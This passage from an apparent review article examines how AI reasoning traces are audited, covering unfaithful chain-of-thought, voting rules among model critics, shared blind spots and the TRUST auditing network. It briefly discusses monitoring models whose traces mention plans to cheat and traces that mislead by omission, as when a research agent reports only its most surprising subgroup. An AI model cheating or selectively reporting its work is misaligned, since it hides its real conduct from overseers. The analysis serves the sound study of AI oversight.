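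The method is more useful for finding why a step went wrong. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and got the correct answer, 147. Reading the text would reveal the mistake but not this cause. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses similar graphs to look for unfaithful traces.

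### What unfaithful traces mean for auditing

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation of a model without further tests. A model does many calculations in parallel, and a trace describes at most a few of them in sequence. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning and estimated that 21.7% rely on traces as accounts of what the model did. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

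An auditor who wants to know whether a conclusion is true often doesn't need to know whether the written steps produced it. The carrying method proves that 36 + 59 is 95, whatever Claude did internally. A Lean proof that passes the tests described earlier is equally good if the model guessed the theorem first and found the argument afterwards. Mathematicians likewise don't ask whether a published proof records how its author found the result.

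This defence works best when the trace contains everything needed to support the conclusion. Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the justification and may rightly accept the diagnosis. But the trace gives her little reason to expect the model to follow the textbook with the next patient, who may resemble the training cases only superficially. A trace can also mislead by leaving something out, as it does when the research agent analyses only its most surprising subgroup.

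A trace that mentions a plan to cheat is a useful warning to someone monitoring a model for bad behaviour, even if the trace is incomplete, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly consider traces more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

Jia and Mu are more pessimistic, arguing that on easy tasks a monitor learns nothing from the trace because the model ignores it, and that on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can intervene. But they overlook auditors who read the finished trace of a hard task before anyone acts on the answer. If a written error led to the wrong answer, these auditors could find it in the trace. Barez and colleagues accept that hard tasks may force a model to use its written steps, and suggest measuring this task by task.

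## Combining auditors who disagree

All the auditors described so far make mistakes or can check only part of a trace, so people who need a dependable verdict often combine the answers of several. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them and on whether the auditors tend to make the same mistakes.

### What different voting rules do

Suppose that reviewers judge proofs correctly 70% of the time, whether the proof is valid or flawed, and that their mistakes are independent. The table shows how five rules would perform. The last column assumes that half the proofs are flawed.

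| Rule | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 | Flawed share of accepted proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 78 | 78 | 78 | 22 |
| Majority of five must accept | 84 | 84 | 84 | 16 |
| Two thirds of five must accept | 53 | 97 | 68 | 6 |
| All five must accept | 17 | 99.8 | 29 | 1 |

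With five reviewers, a two-thirds threshold requires four to accept, one more than a majority, because three out of five is only 60%. Barely half of the valid proofs then pass. Adding a sixth reviewer raises that share to 74%, because four out of six is exactly two thirds.

The stricter rules make sense when accepting a flawed proof does more harm than rejecting a valid one. If half of the proofs are flawed, majority voting is the best of the three five-reviewer rules when accepting a flawed proof does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a valid one. The two-thirds rule is best when it does between about 2.3 and 12.7 times as much harm, and unanimity is best above that.

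Calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same accuracy as a majority vote of three, but takes an average of 2.4 readings per proof instead of 3. If the third reviewer is a specialist who is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 78% to 87%. This is more accurate than a majority vote of five ordinary reviewers and takes about half as many readings.

A committee can also give more weight to reviewers with better track records. Suppose five reviewers make errors independently, and one is right 90% of the time and the other four 60%. With equal votes, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The most accurate rule here weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the reviewer's chance of being right. The best reviewer's vote then counts for 2.20 and each of the others for 0.41, so the other four can't outvote the best one, and the committee is right 90%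 of the time. But each p first has to be estimated by testing the reviewers on steps already known to be right or wrong.

Voting on each step separately can give a different result from voting on the whole proof. Suppose five reviewers read a five-step proof and each rejects a different step. Every step gets four of the five votes, so the proof passes under the two-thirds rule, although all five reviewers think it is flawed. Voting theorists call this kind of conflict a discursive dilemma. The proof should pass only if all five objections are mistaken, and the vote count doesn't show whether they are, so someone has to read them.

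### Voting among lenient critics

Unlike the reviewers in the table, language models are often much better at accepting correct steps than at catching wrong ones. On Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% of correct steps but caught only 14.1% of wrong ones. If five such critics made independent mistakes, a majority vote would catch just 2% of wrong steps. Rejecting every step that at least one critic objected to would catch 53% and still accept 91% of correct steps, raising the balanced F1 from 25 for a single critic to 67.

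This helps explain why Pandit and colleagues gained almost nothing from majority voting. The 53% figure is probably optimistic too, because real critics' mistakes aren't independent.

### When auditors miss the same errors

In a hypothetical committee, no reviewer knows enough to notice the same fifth of all flaws. Each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest, and so still catches 70% overall. The table compares this committee with one whose members make independent mistakes.

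| Number of reviewers | Flaws caught by a majority, independent mistakes (%) | Flaws caught by a majority, shared blind spot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 84 | 79 |
| 21 | 97 | 80 |

If reviewers share a blind spot, going from five reviewers to 21 raises the catch rate by only about one percentage point. Requiring unanimous acceptance wouldn't raise it above 80% either, because no reviewer would object to the flaws in the blind spot.

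Real models show a similar shortfall. In a 2025 paper on their auditing network, TRUST, Huang and colleagues tested six open models on 200 traces with labelled steps. Individually, the models were right 52.1% to 67.7% of the time. If all six had voted and their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 74% of the time, with ties broken at random. Majority voting was actually right 68.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best model alone. The shortfall could come as easily from a shared tendency to accept doubtful steps as from a shared gap in knowledge.

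Overlap is especially concerning when a model judges its own work. Zhao and colleagues found that, when models checked reasoning about audio, most of the stronger critics were less accurate on their own traces than on other models' traces. The gap was largest for the two best open critics, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro's self-checks on Hard2Verify, the cause may be that the model repeats its misunderstanding when it checks, or that its errors are hard for any critic to catch. Either way, it seems sensible to leave the model that wrote a trace off the committee that judges it, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest leaving out closely related models as well.

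### Eight passes that must all accept

Repeated verdicts from one model overlap even more. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench. If eight critics with that acceptance rate made independent mistakes, all eight would accept only 15% of valid proofs.

Kong and colleagues nevertheless require eight acceptances in the automatic pipeline that grades proofs for their benchmark, and this rejects few additional valid proofs. On 94 held-out proofs, their trained critic accepted 81.4% of valid proofs in a single pass and 79.4% when all eight passes had to accept. If the passes had been independent, all eight would have accepted only about 19% of valid proofs. Requiring all eight raised the catch rate from 77.0% to 85.0%, as described earlier, so the balanced F1 rose from 79.1 to 82.1.

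These figures also show that the eight passes usually agreed. A single pass rejected 18.6% of valid proofs, and at least one of the eight rejected 20.6%. So when any pass rejected a valid proof, about 90% of the passes did, on average. The share is almost the same for flawed proofs. This consistency is surprising because Kong and colleagues chose the proofs partly because the model had given inconsistent verdicts on them before it was trained as the critic. Training evidently made its verdicts more stable, but all eight passes still accepted 15% of flawed proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the eight-point gain in the catch rate comes from just a handful of them.

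The modular critic in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* follows the same rule, but it rewrites the proof at the start of each run. Extra runs can add objections but never remove them, so adding runs makes the critic stricter. Rewriting the proof each time may also make the runs less alike, which would explain why, on First Proof's research proofs, extra runs helped this critic a little but barely changed the results of a plain one. The evidence is thin, though, because the improvement amounts to about one error.

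### Sending disagreements to people

Disagreement between cheap auditors can show where to use expensive ones. For AudioProcessBench, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus label every step separately. They chose models from different developers to reduce the risk of shared mistakes. The next stage depended on how closely the two sets of labels matched:

- If the labels matched completely, the trace needed no routine human review, but two people checked a random sample of 200 such traces.
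- If the labels differed slightly, two people labelled the trace independently. A third person settled any disagreement, and the researchers discarded the trace if all three gave different labels.
- If the labels differed greatly, the researchers first discarded traces with poor reasoning, badly divided steps or unreliable labels. The rest went through the same human review.

In the sample of 200, the two people agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time and on the type of error more than 85% of the time. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that labels are reliable when the models agree, but two people can also agree that both models were wrong. It would be more useful to know how often the people overturned the models' labels. If they had overturned none in 200 traces, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%.

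The two models also had the same instructions, which told them to prefer "correct" when they were still unsure what they had heard. That could lead both to accept the same doubtful claim.

Auditors who rarely disagree may be making the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right about 90% of steps, and a person who is right 95% of the time decides whenever they disagree. If the models make independent mistakes, the person reviews 18% of the steps, and the final verdict is right 98% of the time. If both models get the same 6% of steps wrong, the person reviews only 8%, and the final verdict is right 94% of the time.

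### The TRUST network

Huang and colleagues combine referral, voting and payment in TRUST, which they described more fully in April 2026. A language model divides a trace into parts at five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations, and records which parts depend on others. Programs check the operations, models judge most of the easier steps, and people judge the hard ones. For the integral of x²eˣ, for example, a model would assess the plan to integrate by parts twice, and an algebra program would differentiate the final answer to check whether it gives x²eˣ.

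People would judge only 5–10% of the parts but account for most of the cost. Suppose programs check 65 parts of a 100-part trace, models 28 and people seven. At the prices Huang and colleagues give, about 95% of the bill would be for people, so it is important to send them the right parts. TRUST estimates difficulty partly from formal notation, specialised content and the length of the reasoning. But the AI systems in First Proof sometimes covered the hardest step with a brief appeal to "standard arguments", and such a step could look easy by those criteria.

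A committee of several auditors of the same type votes on each part. The auditors submit sealed votes and reveal them only after everyone has submitted, so they cannot copy one another. They can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Each auditor puts down a deposit, called a stake. A part passes if the auditors who accept it hold at least 66% of the committee's total stake.

A larger stake gives an auditor a better chance of selection and a heavier vote. If five auditors have stakes of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, nothing can pass without the largest holder's vote, because the other four have only half of the total. But Huang and colleagues estimate the committee's accuracy with formulas that give every vote equal weight.

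### Testing TRUST's assumptions

Those formulas assume that auditors make mistakes independently, at the rates given earlier of zero for programs, 5% for models and 30% for people. The 5% figure looks far too low, at least for the small models that TRUST would use, some of which have only seven or eight billion parameters. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, the six models were wrong between 32% and 48% of the time. On Hard2Verify, whose steps are harder, Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 65.3% for Qwen3-8B and 48.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is about chance. TRUST would not give models the hardest steps, so their error rate in TRUST might be lower.

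Even an accurate 5% would reveal little, because a model could reach it by accepting every step if only 5% were wrong.

The 30% error rate for people is close to the rates for ordinary readers in the experiments on school mathematics, 26.5% in Zhou and colleagues' study and 32% in Schröppel's. Huang and colleagues apply the 30% rate to specialists such as licensed doctors and mathematicians with doctorates. A single rate is unlikely to fit all of them, since even trained annotators agree much less often on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones.

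There is also a mistake in their worked example. Five people vote on a valid step, and at least four must accept it. Each has a 10% chance of being malicious and always voting wrongly, while honest people make mistakes 30% of the time. Huang and colleagues put the chance that the step passes at 84.7%, but their own formula gives 39%. The chance that any one person votes correctly is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, so the chance that at least four do is

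5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39

A trace passes only if every step on its main line of argument passes, so a valid trace with three such steps would pass only 6% of the time. The same committee would pass about 7% of flawed steps.

A larger committee would not solve this problem, because on average only 63% of the votes on a valid step are in favour. That is below the 66% threshold, so a large enough committee would reject almost every valid step. Huang and colleagues say that TRUST can guarantee correct results even if 30% of participants are malicious. But with their 30% error rate for honest people, only 49% of human votes would then be correct.

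The two-thirds threshold comes from distributed computing, where it protects a network against faulty or malicious machines. Honest machines that follow the same program get the same result, so the threshold only has to protect against the faulty or malicious ones. Honest reviewers often disagree, so the threshold offers much less protection when applied to reviewers.

### When agreement counts as being right

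TRUST pays human auditors for agreeing with the consensus. In the main numerical example, an auditor who agrees earns 6 units, while one who disagrees earns nothing and may lose 8. The chance of that penalty rises as the auditor's reputation falls.

Suppose four auditors overlook a missing case in a proof and a fifth reports it. TRUST records the fifth auditor as wrong because the other four outvote them. If the fifth auditor's reputation was 0.9 out of 1, it falls to 0.81. The auditor also misses the reward of 6 and has about a 37% chance of losing 8. An auditor who expects to be outvoted therefore has a reason not to report a real error.

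The same rule can reward auditors who don't read the steps more than honest auditors who do. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of the segments in model reasoning are correct. If the consensus accepts 80% of steps, an auditor who accepts everything agrees with it 80% of the time, while an honest auditor with a 30% error rate agrees about 70% of the time. At the highest penalty rate, the one who accepts everything earns an average of 4.0 units per step, and the honest one earns 3.0.

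Huang and colleagues recognise this danger and propose planting steps with known errors to expose careless auditors. In this example, honest work would pay better than careless work only if more than one step in eight were a planted error. Planted errors would also let TRUST measure auditors' accuracy without relying on the consensus, although an auditor who is good at finding them may be worse at finding natural ones.

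### How TRUST performed

The table shows the accuracy of TRUST and some alternatives on the 200 labelled traces. Huang and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the votes to simulate malicious auditors.

| Method | Accuracy with no votes reversed (%) | Accuracy with 20% reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4 | 63.4 |
| Majority vote | 68.7 | 61.4 |
| Supermajority vote | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| Weighted vote | 68.1 | 60.9 |
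| Best single model | 67.7 | 60.5 |
| Unanimity | 45.6 | 47.4 |

TRUST did best in both columns, but its lead is modest for a test of this size. In Huang and colleagues' figures, the lead over majority voting shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0 as more votes are reversed, although they write that it grows. The 2026 paper describes reliability improving from 45% to 72.4%, apparently by comparing TRUST with unanimity, the worst rule in the table.

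On another set of 200 questions, TRUST was right 34.1% of the time and majority voting 26.8%. One of the auditors, GPT-OSS-20B, was right 60.9% of the time on its own. As in the earlier example with one expert, giving every auditor an equal vote did worse than using the best auditor alone.

GPT-OSS-20B approved its own traces 44.4 percentage points more often than those of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the other model whose traces it judged. Huang and colleagues conclude from this gap that GPT-OSS-20B was biased, but it is a much larger model and probably wrote better traces. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B also approved GPT-OSS-20B's traces 11.3 points more often than its own. A fair test of bias would compare approval rates for traces of similar quality.

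TRUST got its best result in a small study with people. Fifteen doctoral students in computer science audited reasoning on ten grade-school problems. When they worked within TRUST alongside models and programs, the F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for an audit by people alone. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.074 for TRUST and 0.34 for the human audit. The human audit's probabilities were worse than always answering "50%", which would score 0.25.

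When Huang and colleagues split traces into random or fixed-length pieces instead of TRUST's steps, its F1 fell to 0.40. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how TRUST divides a trace rather than how it counts votes. Ten easy problems are too few to show how it would perform on harder ones. The 2026 paper repeats the figures 0.89 and 0.074 but refers to 30 participants.

### When to keep the disagreement

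A bare pass or fail doesn't show how close the vote was. If five independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time and half of the proofs are flawed, the majority is right 99% of the time after a 5–0 vote, 93% after 4–1 and only 70% after 3–2. Reporting the count requires no extra reviewing and would help users decide when to ask for another opinion. If the reviewers share a blind spot, even a 5–0 vote is less reliable than these figures suggest.

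Some objections should override the vote count. Suppose a trace contains the false factorisation from Bastounis and colleagues' example, and one of five reviewers points out that it fails when x is 0. That objection takes seconds to confirm, so the other four reviewers' acceptances shouldn't decide the outcome. The reviewers should see the objection and vote again, or check it with a program. They can do this without losing their independence if they record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

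In the final stage of *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a model weighs the objections rather than counting votes. It can return the locations of the errors instead of a single verdict. The result still depends on one model's judgement, so the user should be able to read the objections too.

Voting is also a poor way to settle differences in standards. If two referees want a routine derivation written out and three don't, the majority verdict depends on who happens to be on the committee. It would be better to choose a standard in advance or report the verdict under each one. On questions of judgement, such as whether a patient who often falls should take a blood-thinning drug, hearing both sets of reasons helps the patient more than hearing the result of a vote.

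Disagreement can also help experts choose what to read. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which their screening model gave conflicting verdicts, and measured the split using entropy, which is 0 for an 8–0 split, 0.54 for 7–1 and 1 for 4–4. This finds hard cases efficiently but misses flawed proofs that the model accepts every time. Experts may catch some of those by also reading a random sample of the unanimous cases, like the 200 traces that Zhao and colleagues checked.
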